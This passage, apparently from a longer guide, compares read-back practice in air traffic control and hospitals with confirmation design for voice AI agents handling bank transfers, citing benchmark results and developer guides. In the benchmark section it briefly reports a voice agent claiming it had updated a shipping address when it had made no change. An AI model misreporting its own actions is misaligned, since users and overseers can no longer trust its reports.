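The pilot may acknowledge other instructions with a reply that clearly shows he has understood and will comply. In the United States, controllers have the firmer duty. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* points out that official guidance says pilots "should" read back altitudes, headings and runways, while a binding order requires controllers to ensure that read-backs are correct.

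### Words and digits for a noisy radio

Radio removes detail from speech, many aircraft share one channel, and many pilots are not native English speakers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, therefore prescribes a fixed vocabulary. ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007) gives examples of this vocabulary in use.

In English, the names of the letters B, D, P, T and V differ only in a brief consonant that static can hide. Speakers therefore spell with whole words such as Alfa, Bravo and Charlie, which a listener can usually recognise even if part of one is missing. "Five" and "nine" share a vowel, so they become "fife" and "niner". "Three" becomes "tree", which avoids a sound that many languages lack. Speakers say a heading of 250 degrees as "two five zero" because "two fifty" is easy to confuse with "two fifteen".

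Pilots and controllers use fixed phrases for replies that everyday speech does not clearly distinguish. "Roger" means only that the speaker received the message, while "wilco" means that the speaker understood it and will comply. "Affirm" means yes, and "negative" means no or "that is not correct". "Say again" is a request to repeat the message. "Correction" means that the speaker made a mistake and the right version follows. A pilot must not answer "roger" when the controller needs a read-back or a yes or no.

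### How often read-backs go wrong

Kim Cardosi of the US Department of Transportation led studies of recorded radio traffic for the Federal Aviation Administration. Former controllers and pilots analysed 143 hours of tape from periods of moderate or heavy traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered flights between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered runways and their surroundings. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered approach control, which directs aircraft arriving at and leaving busy airports.

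| | En route | Tower | Approach control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of tape | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| Controllers' messages | 3,576 | 8,444 | 9,409 |
| Full or partial read-back | 83% | 65% | 86% |
| Wrong read-backs | 27 | 19 | 81 |
| Wrong read-backs not corrected | 3 (11%) | 7 (37%) | 32 (40%) |

Overall, pilots read back something wrong about once in 170 messages, and controllers corrected two-thirds of these errors. The 11 percent figure for en route traffic is based on only three errors that controllers missed, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29 percent. The tapes also don't show what a pilot misheard if he read nothing back.

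Controllers did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, although errors were rare in both cases. Training and a legal duty to listen probably explain part of the difference. Controllers also have an easier task, because they only have to compare a few values with what they said seconds earlier, while the testers had to work out what an unfamiliar command would do. This suggests that people can catch rare errors if they know exactly what the right answer is.

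Controllers were less careful about who was answering. In 189 further cases, the pilot replied with a different call sign than the controller had used, and in more than half of them nobody corrected it. Controllers could often identify the pilot by voice and by the aircraft's position, and none of these mix-ups caused a serious problem on the tapes. But in one tower recording, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway, and one accepted a landing clearance meant for the other. In approach control, the wrong aircraft answered seven times, and controllers caught it each time.

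### Why listeners hear what they expect

When speech reaches the ear with gaps, the brain fills them with sounds that fit the context. In 1970, the psychologist Richard Warren replaced one speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 reported that no speech sound was missing. Filling gaps this way lets people converse in a noisy room, but it can also make them hear a likely message instead of the actual one.

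In the tower recordings, a controller told a pilot to change to runway "one six left". The pilot, apparently expecting the other runway, read back "one six right".

Expectation also affects what the controller hears, because he is listening for the instruction he has just given. In approach control, one pilot swapped a heading of 310 and a speed of 210, reading back "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading". The controller didn't notice, perhaps because the read-back contained both numbers and both ended in "ten". During busy periods, a controller may already be thinking about the next message while the pilot is reading back the last one.

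Approach controllers caught wrong altitudes more often than wrong headings, missing 3 of 14 altitude errors but 16 of 29 heading errors. (The report's text gives 55 percent as the share of heading errors corrected, but its totals add up only if that is the share missed.) Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch wrong altitudes and radio frequencies more often because they routinely assign the same ones. An unusual value then stands out, whereas almost any heading sounds plausible.

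### Test results and drug orders by telephone

Hospitals use read-back for *critical results*, laboratory findings that signal immediate danger to a patient. A laboratory worker phones the ward, and the person who answers repeats the message. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues tested this at three health care organisations in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004). The laboratories found and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5 percent. Physicians made 6 errors in 95 calls.

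Requesting and hearing the repetition took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found. That is little time to spend to prevent treatment based on the wrong result. But the study doesn't give a catch rate comparable to the controllers', because nobody counted the errors that laboratory staff failed to notice.

Read-back also requires someone suitable to answer the phone. In *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, Harris, Leech and colleagues found that the appropriate provider had not read back the result within five minutes in 49.5 percent of 301 cases. The hospital then began calling the physician who had most recently written in the patient's record instead of the one who had admitted the patient, without changing the read-back itself. The five-minute failure rate fell to 31.3 percent of 201 cases, though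 the rate at 30 minutes did not change significantly.

Spoken drug orders are harder to check because the prescriber may be the only person who knows the correct version. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the body that accredits American hospitals set a goal for the receiver to write down the complete order, read it back and get confirmation from the person who gave it. Unlike a pilot, the nurse therefore waits for an explicit answer.

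Read-back can fail even when it is repeated. *Communication of medication orders by telephone* (Koczmara, Jelincic and Perri, 2006) describes a case in which an anaesthetist ordered 50 to 100 micrograms of the painkiller fentanyl per hour. The nurse heard 5,200, which is 52 times the maximum ordered. She read the order back several times, and the anaesthetist did not correct her, probably because "fifty to a hundred" and "fifty-two hundred" sound almost alike. A pharmacist questioned the dose. The article recommends also reading doses digit by digit, because "five, two, zero, zero" would have exposed the error.

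Canadian railways also require both the controller and the train engineer to write the order on a standard form. The controller authorises it only if the read-back exactly matches his written copy, so he doesn't have to rely on his memory of what he said.

Read-back may also help when everyone is in the same room. *Ensuring Accurate, Timely Medication Orders and Reducing Errors* compared hospital rounds with and without a read-back of the drug orders. The median number of errors per round was 0.3 with read-back and 2.0 without. Read-back took 34 seconds per patient, or about four minutes for a typical round of seven patients, but the median time spent clarifying errors afterwards fell from 8.6 minutes to 1.1. The study was observational, so other differences between the rounds may explain part of the gain. *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin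 and colleagues, 2014) also found a benefit in staged emergencies.

### Short messages and clear replies

In en route traffic, pilots read back 0.4 percent of one-item instructions wrongly, compared with 0.7 percent for three items and 1.4 percent for four. Instructions with five or more items made up about 4 percent of messages but 26 percent of the errors. Cardosi therefore advises controllers to put no more than four items in an unexpected message. In a flight simulation cited by Cardosi and colleagues, pilots made more mistakes after one message with four commands than after two messages with two commands each, which supports splitting long messages.

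Four items is a rough limit. In approach control, the error rate rose from 0.7 percent for one item to 3.6 percent for five but fell again for six. In the tower, message length made little difference, probably because pilots preparing to land or take off know roughly what the controller will say. The reports also counted items differently, with "heading 250" counted as one item in the en route study and two in the approach study.

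The exact summary of the tenant's rent payment contains five items: the amount, her account, the landlord's name, the landlord's account and the date. It would probably work better in two parts when read aloud, although her task is easier than a pilot's because she only has to recognise the details, not repeat them.

A reply should repeat the values, because a bare acknowledgement gives the speaker nothing to check. In the tower recordings, pilots answered 27 percent of messages with only a word such as "roger" and another 7 percent with a click of the microphone button. Like a tap on "Approve", the click shows that somebody pressed a button. Pilots later did better, at least in approach control, where Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full read-backs rose from 60 percent in the 1996 study to more than 82 percent in 2004.

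There is less evidence for a fixed correction phrase, and most of it is examples. One controller started to give a heading, said "correction" and gave 180 degrees, but the pilot read back 120. A listener who hears "correction" knows to discard something but still has to work out what. After a correction, the speaker should repeat the complete new value, and the listener should read it back.

Whoever hears an unclear reply should ask again before anyone acts. On one tape, a pilot's microphone cut off the start of his read-back, so "three six zero" became "six zero", and the controller couldn't know which heading the pilot had heard. At Tenerife in 1977, the co-pilot of a KLM jet read back his route and added "we are now at take-off". The controller answered "OK" and then told him to stand by, but another radio call obscured the second part. The captain, who had no take-off clearance, was already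 accelerating towards a Pan Am jet on the runway. The collision killed 583 people. Controllers and pilots now use the word "take-off" only when a controller gives or cancels take-off clearance.

### Instructions that were wrong when spoken

Read-back can reveal a slip of the tongue if the speaker notices it in the repetition, but not a bad decision, because the repetition matches what the speaker meant to say. In another case from the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a patient received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy warned that it is derived from penicillin, presumably because the patient was allergic. The patient was not harmed. A perfect read-back of "Zosyn" would not have prevented the mistake.

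Some mistakes in spoken orders can only be caught by someone who knows more than the words of the order. Koczmara and colleagues recommend that the prescriber also state what the drug is for, so that the nurse can judge whether the order makes sense. In one of their cases, a second nurse relayed a doctor's spoken order to the patient's nurse. Somebody said "40 of K", meaning potassium chloride, and the patient's nurse wrote down 40 milligrams of vitamin K. The patient was taking a blood thinner, which vitamin K counteracts. A pharmacist thought the dose was unusually high and called the doctor.

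A correct read-back doesn't guarantee correct action either. One pilot repeated a new radio frequency correctly and then dialled the wrong one. Software can prevent this error by using exactly the values that the person approved. But if the tenant has mixed up the month of her Lisbon trip, she will hear "the twelfth of December" and agree. Her agent could catch that mistake only by checking another source, such as the leave dates in her calendar.

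## Voice agents: confirming by speech in noise

When the tenant phones her bank's voice agent, she has to check its read-back as an air traffic controller checks a pilot's, but without a controller's training and perhaps from a noisy railway platform. Voice agents are also much worse than text agents at taking down names and numbers.

### Where errors enter a call

In many voice agents, a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model decides what to do, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. A small model called a turn detector judges when the caller has finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the agent cuts the caller off if the detector responds too soon and feels sluggish if it responds too late. Cutting the caller off is the worse fault when money is involved. If a caller says "twenty-four hundred",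 pauses, and adds "no, sorry, twenty-two hundred", the agent may already be working with the wrong number. Newer *full-duplex* models, which listen and speak at the same time, need no separate detector but can still misjudge a pause.

Telephone lines remove some of the sound of a caller's voice. Background noise such as a station announcement can hide a digit, and speech from a television can add an extra one. Unfamiliar accents also make speech harder to recognise. A speech recogniser can often infer a missed ordinary word from the rest of the sentence, but the rest of "send it to Anna Berg" doesn't show whether the surname is Berg or Burke. Digits are hard to infer for the same reason, and callers group them in different ways. OpenAI's *Realtime 2.0 Prompting Guide*, written for developers of voice agents, gives the example of a number that could be either 119 or 1-19.

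A speech recogniser can also correctly transcribe an answer that was meant for someone else. Suppose a stranger asks the tenant whether the seat beside her is free, just as the agent asks whether to send the money. She says "yes" to the stranger, and the agent could take it as approval to send the money.

### How far voice lags behind text

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) measured the gap on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order, changing a flight or fixing a phone plan. A language model with a synthesised voice played the caller. The agent succeeded at a task if it left the company's database in the right state and gave the caller the required information.

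In the clean condition, callers had American accents and no background noise, though the audio still went through telephone compression. The realistic condition added other accents, street and indoor noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, clean | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Voice, realistic | 26% | 35% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the same tasks in text. GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54 percent, about the same as the best voice agent in clean audio. So a good part of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5 probably comes from weaker reasoning rather than errors in recognizing speech.

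To separate the causes, the researchers added one difficulty at a time to the 114 retail tasks. Average success was 55 percent in clean audio, 51 percent with noise, 47 percent with interruptions and other turn-taking problems, and 44 percent with varied accents. With accents, xAI's agent fell from 48 to 30 percent, while Google's lost one point. These figures are rough, since xAI's agent did better with all the difficulties combined (39 percent) than with accents alone.

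Verifying the caller's identity was the most common obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account. One agent said it had updated a shipping address when it had made no change.

The models in this test are several versions old. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) announced GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model that can pass harder work to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claims that this pair ranks first on Tau3, a newer test of voice agents on complete tasks, and that GPT-Live-1 beats its predecessor by 30 points on a test of turn-taking. *DuplexWorld* (2026) also broadened the testing to 3,825 scored conversations, including spoken navigation. The gap between voice and text is probably smaller than it was in March, but the March scores are a poor basis for estimating the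 change.

### Names, codes and numbers

A transfer depends on a few exact values, and *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested the collection of such values on its own. In each of 200 tasks, an agent had to ask a simulated caller for one missing item, such as a name, a date or an order code, and store it exactly. The caller was unusually helpful, spelling accurately when asked and correcting every wrong read-back.

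A text agent passed all 200 tasks. The voice agents, built on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, got between 14 and 41 percent of items right in all three test conditions (ordinary, noisy, and full of interruptions). Requiring success in all three is a strict standard, but even in the ordinary condition they stored only 64 percent of easy items and 44 percent of hard ones correctly.

Results varied widely by type of item. Agents passed all three conditions for 60 percent of dates, 47 percent of phone numbers and 30 percent of people's names, but only 8 percent of email addresses and 2 percent of medications. Dates and phone numbers have a fixed form, which limits the possible mistakes.

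A bank has a list of the tenant's saved payees, which the agents in this test lacked. Choosing between a dozen names is much easier than transcribing a name that could be anything. GPT-Live-1 supports *keyword biasing*, in which a developer gives the model words that are likely to come up. As with pilots, expectation can cause mishearing, and the model may turn a new payee called Anna Burke into the saved Anna Berg. The agent should therefore say which account it has matched and let the caller answer "someone else".

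*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same weakness in telecom and retail conversations. The agent frequently misrecognised phone numbers even when callers gave them in exactly the format it had requested, which led to repeated questions and more transfers to human operators. It also failed to recognise some callers' names when they spelled them out clearly.

Agents also make mistakes when they speak. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports that agents replaced letters, left out digits and inserted extra ones when reading codes aloud. Ray and Barres found a clear and potentially confusing speech fault in 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the agent utterances they scored. A summary that is exact in the bank's software can therefore be wrong when the caller hears it. She may reject a correct payment or, worse, hear the right account number when the software holds a wrong one.

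Most of these tests use synthetic callers, so the rates may differ for real callers. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) provides recordings of 85 speakers for testing speech recognisers. The recordings contain 1,482 codes, numbers and similar items.

### What a check digit and a read-back leave

Small error rates add up quickly over a long number. If a recogniser gets each digit wrong 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fault in ten digits is

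1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%

Software can catch most of these faults if the last digit is a *check digit*, calculated from the other nine. Payment card numbers also end in a check digit. A single wrong digit always fails the check, so an error can go undetected only if two or more digits are wrong. That happens in 1.6 percent of all numbers, and the errors cancel each other out in about one in nine of those cases, so about 0.18 percent of all numbers would contain undetected errors.

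The table shows how many of 100,000 numbers would still be wrong if reading them back to a caller who is listening corrected nine in ten errors.

| Safeguard | Wrong numbers remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 18,300 |
| Read-back | 1,830 |
| Check digit | 180 |
| Both | 18 |

The check digit does better here and takes none of the caller's time. But it protects only numbers designed to have one. Amounts have none, so 2,500 dollars is as valid as 2,400. It also can't detect when the tenant has read out the wrong person's account number.

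The assumption about the read-back is generous. In Ray and Barres's test, agents often read back an item or asked for its spelling after first getting it wrong, but only 24 to 37 percent of those errors were corrected. Agents often repeated the mistake or invented a new value. If a read-back fixed only 37 percent of errors, 11,500 wrong numbers would remain instead of 1,830. However, many items in that test were harder than a string of digits.

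An enforced gate can at least keep an uncorrected value from causing a wrong payment. If the tenant has rejected an account number and the agent can't get it right, the software should refuse to continue, so that she loses time but the money stays in her account.

A fixed procedure also helps. Ray and Barres repeated their test with instructions that prescribed each step: ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, confirm it, correct it if necessary, and only then submit it. Success in the ordinary condition rose by 15 to 37 points, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. The extra time is worthwhile for a bank transfer, but not for a question about opening hours.

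Checking each value as it arrives helps in calls that need several. Even with the fixed procedure, agents got all the values right in only 64 percent of the calls that needed two or three. This rose to 82 percent when software validated each value and allowed a retry before the agent moved on. The test's software presumably had the right answers to check against, whereas a bank's software can check that an account exists but not that the amount is what the tenant intended.

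### Asking outright or in passing

In *explicit confirmation*, the agent stops and asks, "Transfer 2,400 dollars to Anna Berg, yes or no?" In *implicit confirmation*, it includes the value in its next question, "On what day should the 2,400 dollars go to Anna Berg?" Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but a caller who hears a wrong amount has to ignore the question and object, and an answer of "Friday" doesn't show that she listened to the amount.

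An agent can use implicit confirmation to collect values, such as the date and payee of a payment, but shouldn't treat it as authorisation for any action. Before sending the money, the agent should ask an explicit question that covers every value.

For actions that are easy to reverse, the choice between explicit and implicit confirmation follows the same rule as a coding agent's prompts. The explicit question is worth asking if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the extra time. Suppose explicit confirmation catches 90 percent of errors and implicit confirmation 60 percent (both invented figures), and the explicit question takes 5 more seconds of a caller's time, worth 8 cents. For a restaurant booking where a wrong time would cost 10 dollars, the explicit question is worth asking if the chance of an error is above about 3 percent. For a 2,400-dollar transfer that can't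 be recovered, the threshold is about 1 in 9,000, and every speech recogniser in these tests makes errors far more often than that.

Developers often use the recogniser's *confidence score*, an estimate of whether it transcribed the speech correctly, to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation. A low score is a good reason to ask, but a high score is weak grounds for skipping the question. In Ray and Barres's test, OpenAI's model at its highest reasoning setting got 69 percent of items wrong on first hearing. It checked 66 percent of the wrong items and 50 percent of the right ones, so it was only slightly better than chance at choosing what to check. These figures imply that about 60 percent of the items it left unchecked were wrong. Agents also made no extra effort for the caller voices they understood worst.

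OpenAI's guide bases the decision to confirm mainly on stakes. It recommends looking up harmless information without asking, confirming exact identifiers before using them, and confirming the amount, the target and the consequence before any payment, purchase or cancellation. If a caller asks to pay "the remaining balance", for example, the agent should state the actual sum before charging the card. But the same page's advice for an older model includes a sample instruction to be proactive and not ask for any confirmation. The instruction is meant for obvious requests, and a developer who copies it into a banking agent would remove the safeguard against mistaken payments.

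All of these rules are instructions to a model, so they have the same weakness as Yue's order to her email agent. For GPT-Live, OpenAI makes the developer's own application responsible for permissions and confirmations, which is where an enforced gate belongs. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) reports tests for harmful content, but none of whether the model obtains clear approval before an action. When GPT-Live passes work to another model, that model's safety training still applies and may include asking first. The card reports no test of whether the question and the answer are conveyed accurately through speech.

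### One call, from a misheard amount to a cancellation

The tenant calls the agent from the station platform to repay a friend. She says, "Send twenty-four hundred dollars to Anna Berg on Friday," but an announcement starts halfway through, and the agent records the amount as $2,500.

Software finds one Anna Berg among a tenant's saved payees and checks the balance and the date. The agent asks, "Send two thousand five hundred dollars, that's two, five, zero, zero, to Anna Berg. Is that right?" The tenant answers, "No, twenty-four hundred."

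Her "no" should cancel the pending action immediately, before the agent has worked out the new amount. The old transfer is then already cancelled if another announcement drowns out the rest of her answer. Once the agent understands her, the software creates a new pending action for 2,400 dollars and runs its checks again.

If the agent now said "Got it" and paid, it would be relying on a correction that nobody had checked. Under OpenAI's guide, the agent repeats the full corrected value. For a payment, it should also repeat the other values, because the tenant may have been listening only for the amount. The summary is long, so the agent splits it in two. It first says, "Here is the transfer again. Two thousand four hundred dollars, two, four, zero, zero, to Anna Berg. Is that part right?" She says yes, and the agent continues, "It will leave your checking account on Friday, October ninth,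 and go to her account ending six, six, two, zero. Shall I send it, yes or no?"

Only an answer to the last question can release the money. The software has to store the earlier "yes" as confirmation of two values, not as approval of the payment. Otherwise, a caller who hung up halfway through would have approved a payment without hearing where it was going.

The tenant hears the account number and remembers that Anna has closed that account. "No, cancel it," she says. The agent doesn't ask whether she is sure, because she can easily start again. The gate marks the transfer as rejected, and the agent says, "Cancelled. No money has left your account."

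The agent must wait for the gate's response before it tells the customer that the action went through. The bank can then text her a receipt. In its advice on GPT-Live, OpenAI warns that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" doesn't confirm that any work has started.

### Silence, "uh-huh" and talking over the agent

Some of the rules for unclear answers have test results behind them, while others rest on developers' guides or simple caution.

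| What happens | What the agent should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The caller says nothing | Repeat the question once, then drop the pending action | Guides and caution |
| She says "uh-huh" | Ask for a clear yes or no | Guides, with indirect support from tests |
| She talks over the summary | Stop, respond to her, then read the whole summary again | Product documentation and caution |
| The agent gets the same value wrong twice | Switch to another method | Guides, with support from tests |

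OpenAI's guide gives the model a "wait" function for silence, hold music and background conversation, so that it doesn't keep saying "I'm here" while a caller looks for her card. If the model waited indefinitely after an approval question, the caller would wonder whether the call had dropped, so it can repeat the question once. Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building telephone bots, lets developers handle silence separately from speech the bot didn't understand. This is useful here because the question needs rewording only when the bot didn't understand the reply.

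People often say "uh-huh" to mean "go on". Ray and colleagues measured how often voice agents correctly ignored such murmurs, as well as coughs and remarks to other people. Google's agent did so 54 percent of the time, xAI's 57 percent and OpenAI's 6 percent. In one call, the customer said "Give me a moment" to somebody else, and the agent broke off its own confirmation question to reply. The researchers didn't count how often a murmur set off an action, so their study is evidence that agents react to sounds they should ignore, but not that they mistake those sounds for approval.

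For a large transfer, the agent could ask the caller to say "send twenty-four hundred dollars" instead of "yes". A remark to someone nearby is unlikely to contain those words, and the software can compare the spoken amount with the pending one. But the recogniser will sometimes mishear a valid approval, so requiring a full phrase is too much trouble for a dinner reservation.

When a user speaks over the agent, which developers call *barge-in*, the transcript can include words the user never heard. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, notes that it can stop playing GPT-Live's audio to the user but that the model keeps generating speech until it stops on its own. The log could then contain a complete summary even though the tenant heard only half of it. The software should record how much audio it played and reject a "yes" that arrives before the summary has finished playing.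 Amazon's Lex, a service for building telephone bots, lets developers switch off interruptions for a particular prompt. But a caller who notices a wrong amount must then listen to the rest, so it's better to let her interrupt and then start the summary over.

According to the guide, an agent that fails to understand shouldn't repeat the same request for clarification, and changing the method is sensible. In Ray and Barres's test, agents corrected 26 percent of their initial errors after only a read-back, 24 percent after only spelling, and 35 percent after both. The agents chose when to do each, so the combination may not have caused the improvement. Because even 35 percent is low, after two failures the caller should have a way to finish without speaking.

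### Keypad, screen or operator

The telephone keypad sends a distinct tone for each digit, so noise and accents matter much less than they do with speech. It suits amounts, account numbers and PINs, which a caller on a train wouldn't want to say aloud. The caller can still press the wrong key, so the agent has to read the number back.

Pressing a key is also a good way to approve an action. If the agent says "Press 1 to send or 2 to cancel", it can't mistake a "yes" meant for a neighbour, or a voice from the television, for approval. The software should discard any key pressed before the summary ends, because callers who know a menu tend to press keys without waiting to hear it all.

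Names are awkward to enter on a keypad, and five spoken details are hard to remember. The bank can instead send the exact summary to its app, where the tenant can reread it before approving. A text message is less secure because criminals send fake ones. If the bank sends one, it should contain the payment details but no link, and the tenant should answer in the call or the app.

If none of this works, the agent hands the task to a human operator. A transfer that makes the tenant start from the beginning wastes what she has already confirmed, while one that passes on a tidy summary may hide what she hasn't. Had the call above failed after the first correction, the operator should have received something like this:

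| Item | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Anna Berg, account ending 6620 | Matched to a saved payee; caller has not heard the account number |
| Amount | $2,400 | Caller rejected $2,500; new amount not yet confirmed |
| Date | Friday, October 9 | Heard once, not read back |
| Identity | Normal login | No stronger check completed |
| Money sent | None | Confirmed by the payment system |

The operator should read back the unconfirmed values, then the whole payment. An agent's note of "customer verified" shouldn't replace the bank's own record of which checks the customer passed, since a fraudster who can't get past the agent may try to reach a helpful operator instead. The pending action must also be cancelled, or the operator and the agent could each send the money.

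### A voice as proof of identity

Some banks have let customers identify themselves by voice, comparing a spoken phrase with a stored *voiceprint*. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used his date of birth and an AI-generated copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. In December 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated audio to impersonate people and gain access to their bank accounts. A short recording from social media may be enough to copy a voice.

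OpenAI's testers examined voice cloning and impersonation before GPT-Live was released, and according to the system card, the model complied with OpenAI's policies by default. This limits misuse of only one product, so a bank that takes calls still has to deal with voices generated by others.

Neither the European Banking Authority nor NIST treats a matching voice as enough by itself. The European Banking Authority's 2019 opinion on strong customer authentication lists voice recognition among the biometrics that can count as one of the two required proofs. NIST's digital identity guidelines, written for US federal agencies, accept a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone. NIST's approach is safer for a telephone agent, because a thief with a cloned voice may also know the customer's password or date of birth but is less likely to have the customer's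 phone.

A bank can ask more questions when a caller's voice doesn't match, but it shouldn't release 2,400 dollars to a new payee just because the voice does match. For that payment, the agent should request step-up authentication, such as a passkey tap in the bank's app while the call continues.

The tenant can't identify the bank by voice either. If an agent calls and asks her to approve a transfer, she should hang up and dial the number on her card.

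### Callers who cannot use a screen

Moving every difficult confirmation to an app would shut out some of the people who depend most on the telephone, including people without a smartphone and people whose hands can't manage a touchscreen. Many blind people use smartphones with software that reads the screen aloud, so an app works for them if its developers have labelled the amount, the payee and the buttons properly. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required consumer banks in the EU to offer identification, security and payment methods that people with disabilities can use.

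A caller who has only speech needs a summary in short parts, digits read one at a time, and the option to say "repeat" as often as she likes. She may also need longer to answer. A time limit protects customers who abandon a call, but it can cut off those who speak slowly or stammer. The agent should ask whether the caller wants more time before it cancels the pending action. This doesn't weaken the confirmation requirement, because the action doesn't run while the agent waits.

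Accents also affect who can use a voice agent. In Ray and Barres's test, the gap between the best- and worst-understood caller voices was 15 to 28 points, depending on the model. An agent that treats every misunderstanding as the caller's fault ("Sorry, could you repeat that clearly?") will repeatedly frustrate the same people. They should be able to reach an operator without failing with the agent first.

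Some callers can't use their voice. A deaf customer may call through a relay service, in which an operator speaks the words she types. A voiceprint check would then test the operator's voice, and a rule requiring an immediate spoken "yes" would reject her while she was still typing. The bank could instead accept a passkey and a typed approval, which are stronger proof than her voice.
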